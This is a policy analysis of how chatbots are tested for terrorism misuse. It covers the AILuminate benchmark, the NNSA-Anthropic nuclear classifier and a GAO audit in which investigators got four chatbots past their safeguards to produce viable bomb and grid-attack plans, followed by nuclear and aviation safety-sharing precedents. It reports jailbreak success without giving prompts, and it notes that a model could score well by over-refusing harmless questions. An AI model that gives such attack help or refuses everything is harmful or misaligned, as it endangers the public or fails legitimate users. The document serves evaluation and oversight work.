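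MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* (May 2026) lists the organisations participating in the working group. They include all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), as well as NVIDIA and Cohere. xAI, Mistral, GIFCT and Tech Against Terrorism are not listed. The list covers any organisation whose staff have collaborated, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

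Developers can keep a grade from being published. MLCommons lists three models, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for the French test but are missing from the results. It says their developers either prohibit benchmarking or asked it to omit the results, but doesn't specify which reason applies to which developer. Ghosh, the AILuminate paper's first author, works for NVIDIA, so a company whose staff help write the test can still keep a model out of the published results.

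Under a policy announced in 2025, MLCommons gives developers notice and a practice test before including their models in the benchmark. This gives them time to fix faults. But a developer whose model did badly in the practice test could also ask to be left out, and the published grades would make the industry look safer than it is. MLCommons names the missing models, which at least lets customers ask why they were left out. Nobody may publish the practice result instead, because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow only official results. The guidelines also forbid comparisons with other benchmarks.

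A developer who disputes an official grade can write to MLCommons, which promises to investigate if the grade differs greatly from the practice grade. The developer cannot see the answers that failed, and people check only a small sample of the graders' work. A terrorism test would need more review than this. An independent expert could examine the disputed answers without showing the developer the hidden prompts. Checking 1,200 apparent violations at one minute each would take 20 hours.

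### Criticism and MLCommons' replies

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people close to the project. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the team behind v0.5 found flaws that would give users "a false sense of safety". More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on correcting these flaws for v1.0, and found others. Ghosh and colleagues published a list of about 50 possible failures and their remedies, noting which remedies MLCommons had adopted. For instance, MLCommons had not arranged to search the internet for leaked prompts. A terrorism task force could publish a similar list without revealing anything dangerous.

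Cisco (2026) objects that AILuminate and similar benchmarks understate the risk because each test sends the model only one message. Cisco sells AI security products, but MLCommons agrees on the main point. Ghosh and colleagues accept that an expert who adapted to a model's answers would get far more violations. In a preliminary study for the project, automated rewriting raised the success rate of prompts from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. MLCommons has left longer conversations to future versions.

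MLCommons also admits that a model could do well by refusing everything, though it considers such models outliers. A model that is useful on other topics could still refuse harmless questions about terrorism, and AILuminate has no harmless prompts to detect this.

MLCommons responds to concerns about conflicts of interest by pointing to its directors' legal duties, its open process and its outside suppliers. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat'", but this is less convincing when a better grade can help sell a product. Keeping the prompts and graders secret makes cheating harder, but it also means outsiders must rely on MLCommons' word that it grades its sponsors and their competitors alike.

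## Government testers: expert knowledge, classified tests and a public audit

MLCommons bought its prompts from three suppliers and has not reported using terrorism experts to check how its graders mark answers. Governments employ weapons scientists, bomb technicians and intelligence analysts who could help write prompts and check the grading. These officials can also work with classified material and run tests that might get a private group into legal trouble. One US agency has used such knowledge to help Anthropic build a safeguard, and another has tested four chatbots without telling their developers.

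### The nuclear classifier

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. A company cannot easily check whether its model gives away nuclear secrets, because its own staff are not supposed to know them. NNSA's experts therefore did the red teaming, first on Claude 3 Sonnet and then on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they worked in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

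After a year of this, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones.

The two sides then had to find out whether the classifier worked. NNSA could not reveal classified material, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they got round this with synthetic prompts, meaning invented ones:

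1. NNSA supplied some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used the examples to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
3. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
4. NNSA checked whether each label was right. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

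In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts with no false alarms, and that 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that it labelled the other 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts as harmless.

If the only errors were missed harmful prompts, the harmful share of the test set, *h*, satisfies 0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* is about 0.73. A set of 300 prompts would have had about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11, and about 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

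Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because almost everybody who talks to a chatbot about nuclear weapons is harmless. Suppose 100,000 people do so and 100 of them are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

Anthropic, which runs the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, has met this problem in practice. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which looks at several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also correctly flagged prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic is satisfied with the classifier's performance on real conversations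 but gives no detection or false-alarm rates for them.

Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, so that any company could build a similar safeguard with NNSA. It did not specify whether they would get the indicators, the classifier or only a description of the method, and its announcement did not name any company that had accepted the offer.

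### Could the same method work for terrorism?

A terrorism task force could copy most of this procedure. Bomb technicians and counter-terrorism officers would write the indicators, the host would generate synthetic prompts from them, and the same officials would check the labels. The officials would not have to reveal an informant or read anybody's private messages. The host could also use the prompts in a benchmark if it hid some of them from the developers who received the indicators.

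Nuclear weapons suit the method unusually well, though, because the most important knowledge is secret and few people have an innocent reason to ask for it. Much of what an attacker would want to know about guns, vehicles or public buildings is openly available, and hunters, novelists, event organisers and journalists ask about the same things. A terrorism classifier would probably raise more false alarms, so its test set would need many more harmless prompts than the 80 or so in Anthropic's.

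Governments have fewer technical secrets to protect about car bombs and rifles, but they may know what plotters have typed into chatbots. An agency could turn foiled plots it has never disclosed into indicators or invented prompts without identifying the suspects. The benchmark would then reflect what terrorists ask as well as what its designers imagine.

### Which subjects government testers cover

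The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute test models more regularly and on more subjects. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work that began with consultations and developed into continuing tests. Both bodies got access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development. This is a large advantage over Tech Against Terrorism and CCDH, which could test only what was already on the market.

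In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with members from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. TRAINS differs from the task force Tech Against Terrorism offered because its members are government bodies, not developers. But it shows how a host could borrow experts from several agencies without employing them all.

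On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered classified benchmarking of models' cyber capabilities. At a House hearing that month, the chair said the committee had spent months in round tables, hearings and briefings with AI laboratories and cyber companies, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

| Arrangement | Main subjects | Would it cover a shooting or a car bomb? |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA's work with Anthropic | Nuclear weapons | No |
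| CAISI's agreements | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Probably not |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, criminal misuse | Possibly, as a crime |
| TRAINS | Nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities | Possibly, if the target were infrastructure |
| Order of June 2026 | Cyber capabilities | No |

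Hadley's complaint that the American agreements miss ordinary terrorism is largely true of their stated priorities. TRAINS and the British institute have wider remits that could cover some ordinary attacks, but neither is known to have published a result on guns, knives or homemade bombs. Officials may have tested these subjects privately, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

CCDH, XGuard, FORTRESS and Tech Against Terrorism have each measured parts of the subject, and in 2026 US government auditors tested whether chatbots would help with a car bomb. But there seems to be no government test of ordinary terrorism that officials repeat on each new model.

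If the government runs a copy of the model in its own secure environment, as NNSA did with Claude, it should be able to keep a classified benchmark's prompts from the developer. This would be an advantage over AILuminate, whose hidden prompts the developer of a closed model could copy. But the developer's engineers may not be allowed to see why their model failed. They would need either security clearances or an unclassified summary good enough to work from, like NNSA's list of indicators.

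### Several states running one test

Governments have also shown that they can run a common test across borders. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in 2024, has carried out several joint exercises. In one, Singapore led participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts.

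The prompts covered five subjects: privacy, violent crime, nonviolent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. An AI judge and human annotators both graded the answers. The participants found that a model's safeguards were stronger in some languages and subjects than in others, and that the AI judge's reliability also varied. A task force that used only software to grade answers could therefore wrongly rate a model as safe in some languages because the software had missed unsafe answers.

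This precedent is useful because Tech Against Terrorism's pilot covered only English, while terrorist groups recruit and plan in many languages. A word-for-word translation may miss the slang or religious references that a local extremist uses. National institutes could provide native speakers who know this vocabulary, and a common protocol would keep their results comparable.

The exercise was easier than a terrorism test would be, however. Both models were open-weight, so the participants did not have to persuade a developer to give nine governments access. The exercise also had no terrorism category. Governments disagree about which groups are terrorists and don't share all their intelligence even with allies, so a joint test would probably have to use unclassified prompts and describe what a user wants to do without relying on any country's list of banned groups.

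### The audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, normally reviews government programmes. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users and, without the developers' knowledge, tried to get four chatbots to help them plan attacks. GAO completed its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November.

Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator, had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and the economy. Pfluger (2026), a Republican congressman, sent GAO a separate request about AI and terrorism on 17 March, in which he raised cheap, tailored propaganda and the arrival of AI agents.

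GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose the four platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It then split them at random into two pairs. One pair was tested on a scenario about an explosive device intended to cause mass casualties, and the other on a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

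All four chatbots resisted at first, but each eventually gave information that could help an attacker. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that two produced information on a vehicle bomb, one on attacking the grid with a drone and one on attacking it with firearms. The investigators used common techniques to get past the safeguards. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours, though GAO cautions that the time needed would vary with the subject and the user's experience.

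GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the device would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. An expert's confirmation is much stronger evidence than an AI grader's verdict. Checking all the answers in a benchmark with tens of thousands of them this way would be impractical, but a host could send the most serious ones to such experts.

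GAO judged the plans "largely viable", but they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK reports that some maps were wrong, some answers overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed date did not match a scheduled event. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the work, told Cybernews that the two chatbots in the bomb scenario were "free of hallucinations". However, the wrong date probably came from one of the two bomb plans, since only they seem to have included exact dates, so Walsh may have meant only the instructions for the device.

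GAO's investigators assessed only whether the information could help with planning an attack. They could not safely test every instruction, and GAO did not claim that an attack would have succeeded. Homeland Security Newswire describes a chatbot's refusal as one weak defence among several, and says its importance depends on the defences behind it, most of which are unfinished.

### The companies' objections

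Anthropic objected that GAO could not measure uplift because it had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

That answer is hard to reconcile with GAO's own summary, where GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO measured the hours but had no group doing the same work without AI, so the weeks and months are an estimate. To test the claim, one group of investigators would have to use a chatbot and another a search engine, and experts would have to rate the plans without knowing which group produced them. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot used a search baseline, but it compared single answers, not complete plans.

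Anthropic also pointed out that nobody could fairly compare the four chatbots, because the investigators had not tested them on the same scenario. GAO accepted this and the criticism that there were too few trials for statistical significance. If the investigators' approach worked only half the time, they would still have succeeded in all four tests one time in 16. The audit shows that determined users could get a plan from these products, but it gives little idea of how often they would succeed.

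OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own information, outside research and analysis. According to MeriTalk, the investigators did use outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO referred OpenAI to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information useful for an attack. Both claims could be true. A future audit could show how much the model contributed by recording where each part of a plan came from and asking an expert to rate only the parts the model supplied.

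OpenAI also reran the requests that had produced 325 of ChatGPT's responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged three of the original responses to have breached its policies, and that Astra refused the requests that had led to them. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Replaying old requests is also an easier test than a new attempt, because a real user who was refused would try something else.

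Three bad responses in 325 is a rate of 0.9 per cent, which AILuminate would grade as Very Good, based on the reference rate its jailbreak benchmark implies. Yet GAO got the information it wanted from ChatGPT and the other three. Walsh recalled one company saying that, of its model's answers to more than 300 prompts, a third were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. He replied that the investigators had still got the information they were after.

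The gap between these two views is a problem for any benchmark that scores answers one at a time. A plan can consist mostly of harmless answers, and a persistent user needs only a few harmful ones to complete it. A task force would need to report how often testers reached a dangerous goal, as well as how many answers broke the rules.

SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, which some sources still call xAI, pointed out that GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States, which the company treats as less risky than free or foreign ones. Its safeguards might therefore have been stricter with other users. The result is still relevant because an attacker can buy a subscription too. A shared test could use several types of account and report the results for each type separately.

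### What only a secret test could find

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, both companies knew about the tests and relaxed some safety filters. GAO instead tested the products as customers use them, including the systems that watch for suspicious accounts. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that both platforms in the grid scenario later removed some of the information they had given. GAO could not determine whether these removals were safety measures or errors.

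Deleting an answer after a user has read it does little to stop an attack. Suspending the account late could still help if it prompted the company to examine the account and call the police. Tests agreed with developers in advance rarely measure this response, because the developer knows whose account it is. A task force could arrange for its host to test members without notice a few times a year. Each company would consent to the tests in general and name one or two people who could stop a false alarm from reaching the police.

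### What GAO kept back

GAO withheld the prompts and used letters in place of the chatbots' names when describing what each had done. IBTimes UK and MeriTalk report that GAO also withheld the techniques, while Homeland Security Newswire says the report lists general types of technique but not the investigators' wording. Walsh told Cybernews there had been "rigorous internal debate" about publishing at all, but that staying silent would have been like "putting your head in the sand".

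Withholding the prompts made the tests harder to copy, but it may also have hindered the companies in correcting the faults. Anthropic thanked GAO for its care with sensitive material but asked for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI evidently knew enough of the prompts to run them again. GAO could protect the public and still help the companies by giving each one, in confidence, the full record of the test on its own product.

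GAO handled the companies' right of reply better than Tech Against Terrorism, which gave them one day to comment in October. GAO published the companies' written replies, at least three of them from October, in its report and answered the main objections. But more than five months passed between the tests and the public release, and all four companies said they had improved their products in the meantime. A task force would need to report urgent faults to developers immediately and leave the formal replies for later.

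### Gains and costs of a government partner

Governments can offer a task force three things it would struggle to get elsewhere. Officials with security clearance can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons and plots. Government testers have more legal protection than a charity that asks a chatbot how to bomb a hotel, although a charity working with them would not automatically share that protection. Governments can also pass on intelligence about new methods before they become public.

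Secrecy is the most obvious drawback. If officials classify a result, customers cannot use it to choose a product, and academics cannot check the grading. NNSA avoided some of these problems by writing indicators that Anthropic could use. But the public can rely only on the two partners' claims about how well the classifier works, and both have an interest in its success.

Relying on one government would also limit who joins the task force. The House committee that held the June hearing had opened a joint investigation with the select committee on China into the spread of Chinese AI models. MiniMax, whose model was among the safest in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, would have little reason to give an American agency an unreleased model, and the agency might not want to tell a Chinese company about weaknesses it had found. French or Emirati developers could have similar but milder concerns.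 The international network could spread this dependence across several governments, each of which could advise on the test without controlling it.

Political change can redirect a government's work at short notice. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025 and directed it towards cyber, biological and chemical risks. Four months earlier, the British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and given it a team on criminal misuse. The next change of priorities could bring terrorism more attention or less. GAO carried out its audit at one senator's request, and it is not obliged to repeat the audit when the companies release new models.

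These drawbacks are easier to accept if governments advise the host instead of running the test. They could supply indicators, check a sample of the grading and carry out an occasional secret audit. If a government withdrew, the task force would lose some expertise but keep its prompts, graders and members.

### How audit duties could give a test force

None of these tests compels a company to do anything. The institutes' work with Anthropic is voluntary. GAO usually recommends changes to the agencies it reviews, but made no recommendations here because it was examining private products. Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI safety. She has called for stronger safeguards before release, regular updates, and reports to the police when companies see illegal activity.

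New audit duties, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, could partly address the lack of enforcement by making developers answer to an outside auditor. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

An audit would help with terrorism only if the auditor had a reason to examine that risk. Heath found that none of the three largest developers' risk frameworks treats terrorism as a separate risk, so auditors who only check whether a developer has followed its own framework may never consider terrorism. To close this gap, a legislature could name terrorism in the law, or a developer could add it to its framework.

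The host could give each developer a dated list of the faults it had found, graded by severity. The auditor could then ask what the developer had done about each fault, without needing to run the test or see the hidden prompts. The developer could still dispute a fault, but it would have to explain its reasons to the auditor, who could report that the explanation was inadequate.

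## Nuclear power and airlines: confidential peer inspection and pooled incident data

An auditor can follow up a fault only if somebody has found and recorded it, but companies are reluctant to keep records that a court, regulator or competitor could use against them. American nuclear operators and airlines faced this problem decades before AI developers did. Nuclear operators responded by inspecting one another's plants in confidence, and airlines by pooling their incident records through a neutral organisation that removes the names. But in both industries a government agency can also stop a company from operating.

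### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it still pays for. INPO is separate from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses the plants. It evaluates each plant in roughly this way:

1. A team that includes staff from other operators visits the plant and compares what it sees with INPO's criteria.
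2. The team reports the plant's strengths and the areas that need improvement.
3. INPO gives the site a score from 1, the best, to 4.
4. INPO passes on lessons that other plants could use, usually without naming the plant they came from.

INPO does not publish the results, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, so a poor score embarrasses them in front of their peers. It can also raise an operator's insurance premiums, because the operators' common insurer takes the scores into account.

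Nuclear plant operators control INPO, the body that judges them, much as GIFCT's founding companies control GIFCT. An account of INPO in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents from member utilities, elected each year by the members. One might expect such a board to judge its own members' plants leniently.

Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that after Three Mile Island, a crisis of confidence threatened the survival of the whole nuclear power industry, including companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Each operator's future depended on how well the worst operator ran its plant. Operators also depend on each other financially, because American law requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

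Rees, who conducted well over 100 interviews, presents INPO as a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. But unlike AI developers, most American electricity companies in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so a company that told others about a faulty valve did not risk losing customers to them.

INPO's contribution is hard to separate from the regulator's, because the accident strengthened both. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, attributes two decades of better performance to the utilities' safety culture, a strong independent regulator, INPO, and rules that concentrate on the largest risks. A trade association has little reason to exaggerate a regulator's contribution, so this is fairly good evidence that the NRC mattered.

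Other accounts give even more weight to outside pressure. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds evidence that nuclear plants became safer when the industry lost the favourable political and regulatory treatment it had enjoyed since 1954. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces nuclear safety culture to protest movements whose activists opposed new plants and learned enough engineering and law to identify each plant's faults.

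INPO and the regulator, the NRC, remain close. According to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), the NRC's chair took part in a public conversation at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025. INPO's record is therefore evidence of what peer inspection can do alongside a regulator that can shut a plant, but not of what it would achieve alone.

### How airlines pool their incidents

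American airlines also began to cooperate after disasters. Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, and in February 1997 a White House commission told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. That year the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to study what causes accidents and agree on remedies. In October 2007 they added a shared database, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). Seven airlines joined at first, and more than 220 operators now take part, according to ASIAS's *About* page.

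Members mainly contribute voluntary reports from pilots and other staff about mistakes and dangerous situations, and data recorded by the aircraft, such as speed and height. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation with no commercial interest in the data, holds it. ASIAS promises that each member still owns what it submits and that no other member can look at it directly. An inspector general's audit, *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013), says that MITRE may use the data only for sharing safety information, as the programme's executive board directs.

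MITRE removes names from the records and combines them, so analysts can read a pilot's report alongside the flight recorder's data for the same flight. The analysts look for patterns, and a working group of members examines anything that could affect the whole aviation system. If a problem looks serious, safety teams from government and industry study it further, and CAST may then develop a remedy for airlines to adopt voluntarily.

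In return, each member can compare its own record with an anonymous industry average. NBAA's *safety data sharing*, from the trade association for business aviation, points out that many operators fly too little to understand their risks from their own data alone. A small AI developer with few users would be in the same position, since it might never see the dangerous requests that a large one sees every day.

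### Protection from punishment, and its limits

The system depends on people admitting mistakes. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of the runway at an airport without a control tower. The crew reported the mistake and talked freely to investigators because they did not expect punishment, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). They said they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the outage could have misled other crews. If the pilots had not reported their mistake, the airport might have taken longer to find the fault.

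This protection covers honest mistakes. The FAA still takes legal action over reckless behaviour, flagrant violations and refusal to correct a problem, and it can revoke an airline's right to operate. CAST's remedies are nominally voluntary, but FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified, and they can watch an airline more closely if it has not.

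### What the 83 per cent fall can show

Supporters of the system often cite an 83 per cent fall in the risk of death on American commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, on the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, credits the fall to CAST's measures. The FAA more cautiously credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Almost none of the fall can be credited to the pooled database, ASIAS, because CAST was already reporting the 83 per cent figure when ASIAS began in autumn 2007.

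Flying was also becoming safer anyway. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has roughly halved every ten years for five decades. If American flights had followed that trend, a risk indexed at 100 in 1998 would have fallen to 50 by 2008, but it fell to 17. The further drop of 33 points would then be due to CAST together with everything else that made the decade unusual.

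Such figures are based on few accidents, so a single crash can change them noticeably. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) measures risk in "full planeload equivalents", in which a crash that kills half the people on board counts as half a planeload. Over those 23 years, 65 accidents added up to 13.9 planeloads, or about six per decade. Raw death counts vary even more. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists one death in 1998, 531 in 2001 (the year of the September 11 attacks) and three in 2008.

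The better evidence for sharing comes from particular remedies. Aircraft carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Voluntary reports in ASIAS showed that the device sometimes gave warnings that pilots thought were wrong, and that pilots were beginning to take it less seriously. Analysts worked out what set off the false alarms, CAST developed changes to prevent them, and pilots then reported fewer. By 2018 CAST had adopted more than 100 remedies, the latest 22 of them based on ASIAS data. Nobody can say how many deaths these changes prevented, but airlines probably could not have designed some of them without one another's records.

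### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025 an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. ASIAS had begun studying the risk of midair collisions in 2008, and its members had reported the danger at this airport many times. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the government's accident investigator, examined why nobody had acted on the data.

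In the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), investigators found 85 pilot reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 18 a year. Another FAA system, which tracks aircraft positions, showed them passing within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month, or roughly 260 times for every pilot report. Many of these encounters were probably not alarming, because the pilots could see each other, but the comparison shows how little of the traffic problem the voluntary reports captured. A task force that relied on developers to report their own failures would have the same difficulty. A fixed benchmark would help, as the position data could have, because it measures every model whether or not anyone reports a failure.

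ASIAS could have used the position data but did not actively monitor it. The FAA's air traffic organisation had even more data and also missed the danger. Its tracking system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none as a near collision. They judged each event individually and looked mainly for broken rules. According to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy complained that the FAA still lacked a simple definition of a close call. Members of a task force would need to agree in advance which test results require action, because otherwise each reviewer could find a reason not to act.

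The people best able to act often lacked the information. The Army did not belong to ASIAS, and the airline was a member but could not see the position data. Helicopter operators mostly did not know that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and when one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The NTSB listed the lack of effective data sharing among the factors that contributed to the accident, and recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in a close call. Similarly, a developer outside the task force might never learn that an attacker had used its model, even if a task force member had found evidence of this on its own platform.

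Fear of punishment also persisted. FAA employees told investigators that managers discouraged them from reporting problems that made their facility "look bad", according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. A promise from the regulator or the host does not protect employees from retaliation by their own managers, so an AI developer would have to make its own promise not to punish safety staff for reporting problems.

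The failures seem to extend beyond the one night that one investigation examined. *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, also found that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information. The National Academies had earlier called CAST and ASIAS invaluable for managing immediate risks, but suggested that they might not be the best forum for hazards that nobody yet knew about. This limitation would matter more for AI, because developers often replace a model within months, whereas an effort to reduce the risk of collisions between aircraft arriving at Denver's airport took a decade.

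### Do AI developers depend on one another?

AI developers share a reputation to some extent. Engadget's headline on the CCDH study was that most chatbots would help plan violent attacks, and few readers would remember the exceptions. A massacre clearly planned with a chatbot could lead to new laws for every developer, including the careful ones.

But a developer can also gain from a competitor's failure. Claude's good results in the same study could attract worried customers, who can switch chatbots in a minute. Blame would also be harder to assign for an attack than for a meltdown. Nobody doubted that the reactor at Three Mile Island had failed, but experts still argue over how much chatbots have helped any terrorist. Developers may therefore meet to protect their shared reputation but reveal little to each other.

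AI models also differ from one another more than airlines' fleets do. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft, so a fix that works for one usually works for the rest. AI developers train their models separately and keep the details secret, so each company has to find its own fix, even though a trick that defeats one model may well defeat another. The comparison with airlines fits better where several companies build products on the same open-weight model and therefore share the same weakness.

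Foreign models weaken the comparison further. When INPO improved an American plant, the people living near it became safer whatever happened at plants abroad. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum made their models safer, an attacker could still download a less safe one from a developer in another country. After the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators extended peer inspection across borders by forming the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which has Russian and Chinese members. That is an encouraging precedent for including Chinese AI developers, but the association inspects plants that have owners and fixed addresses, and it could not inspect thousands of altered copies of a model.

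Disclosure is also riskier for AI developers than for nuclear operators. If INPO warns its members about a valve that sticks, a saboteur who reads the warning still has to get into a plant, whereas anyone with an account can use a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a bomb. A warning about a model is more like a report on gaps in a plant's guard patrols, which an operator would share with far fewer people than a warning about a valve.

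### What depends on a regulator

AI developers have no common insurer, and no American authority can withdraw their licence, because they don't need one. They could still copy some parts of the older systems:

| Feature | Could developers copy it without a regulator? |
|---|---|
| Inspectors from other companies | Yes, under contracts that protect trade secrets |
| A neutral organisation that holds the data | Yes |
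| Comparison with an anonymous average | Partly, because members of a small group may identify one another |
| Joint choice of remedies | Yes, but nobody could make a member adopt them |
| Protection from punishment | Only from the host and other members; the authorities would have to promise not to fine or prosecute |
| Higher premiums for poor performers | Only if insurers agreed to use the results |
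| Loss of the right to operate | No |

Anonymity is easier to protect with 220 members than with six. If six developers have an average failure rate of 5 per cent, their rates add up to 30. A developer that scored 2 can work out that the other five scores add up to 28. If four of those have been published and add up to 10, the last must be 18. Chatbots also have recognisable styles, so removing a company's name from an answer might not hide which model wrote it. The host could give each developer only its own result and its position in a broad band, such as the upper or lower half.

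Airlines have a reason to report their own mistakes to the FAA, because it could punish them but usually chooses not to if they report. An industry task force couldn't offer AI developers the same incentive, because it would have no power to punish them. It could promise not to publish faults that developers report themselves, but this would give little reason to report to a developer that could keep the fault secret anyway.

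### Does secrecy protect the worst performers?

Confidentiality can shelter a company that does not improve. A family living beside a plant that INPO rates 4 never sees the score. The operator can reassure the public by mentioning its INPO membership, although membership doesn't distinguish its plant from the best in the country. An AI developer with the worst results in a confidential test could use its task force membership in the same way.

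Defenders reply that companies would hide their faults if inspectors published them, and the taxiway landing supports this argument. Nuclear operators can also point out that the public does not depend on INPO alone, because the NRC does its own inspections and publishes the findings. The public has no comparable source on how AI models respond to terrorists, apart from occasional outside tests such as CCDH's.

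Secrecy can also obstruct people who investigate failures. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that even the NTSB received summaries of ASIAS data only case by case. After the Washington collision, the NTSB recommended a public database of close encounters between aircraft, based on an objective definition, but did not ask for the pilots' confidential reports. A task force could similarly publish each model's score on the common test while keeping staff reports confidential. Developers could then admit faults without publicity, but could not use confidentiality to hide a bad score.

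## Legal limits: terrorism law, tests for child-abuse imagery and competition law

A host that publishes scores and keeps the test material confidential still needs a legal right to hold that material. If a chatbot answers a test prompt with workable bomb-making instructions, the tester's log contains them, and possessing them can be a crime in Britain even if nobody intends to use them. Sending the log to the developer can raise a separate legal problem. Task force members sell competing products, so competition law limits what they may agree on. Privacy law applies once they discuss real users.

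### Storing and sending a harmful answer in Britain

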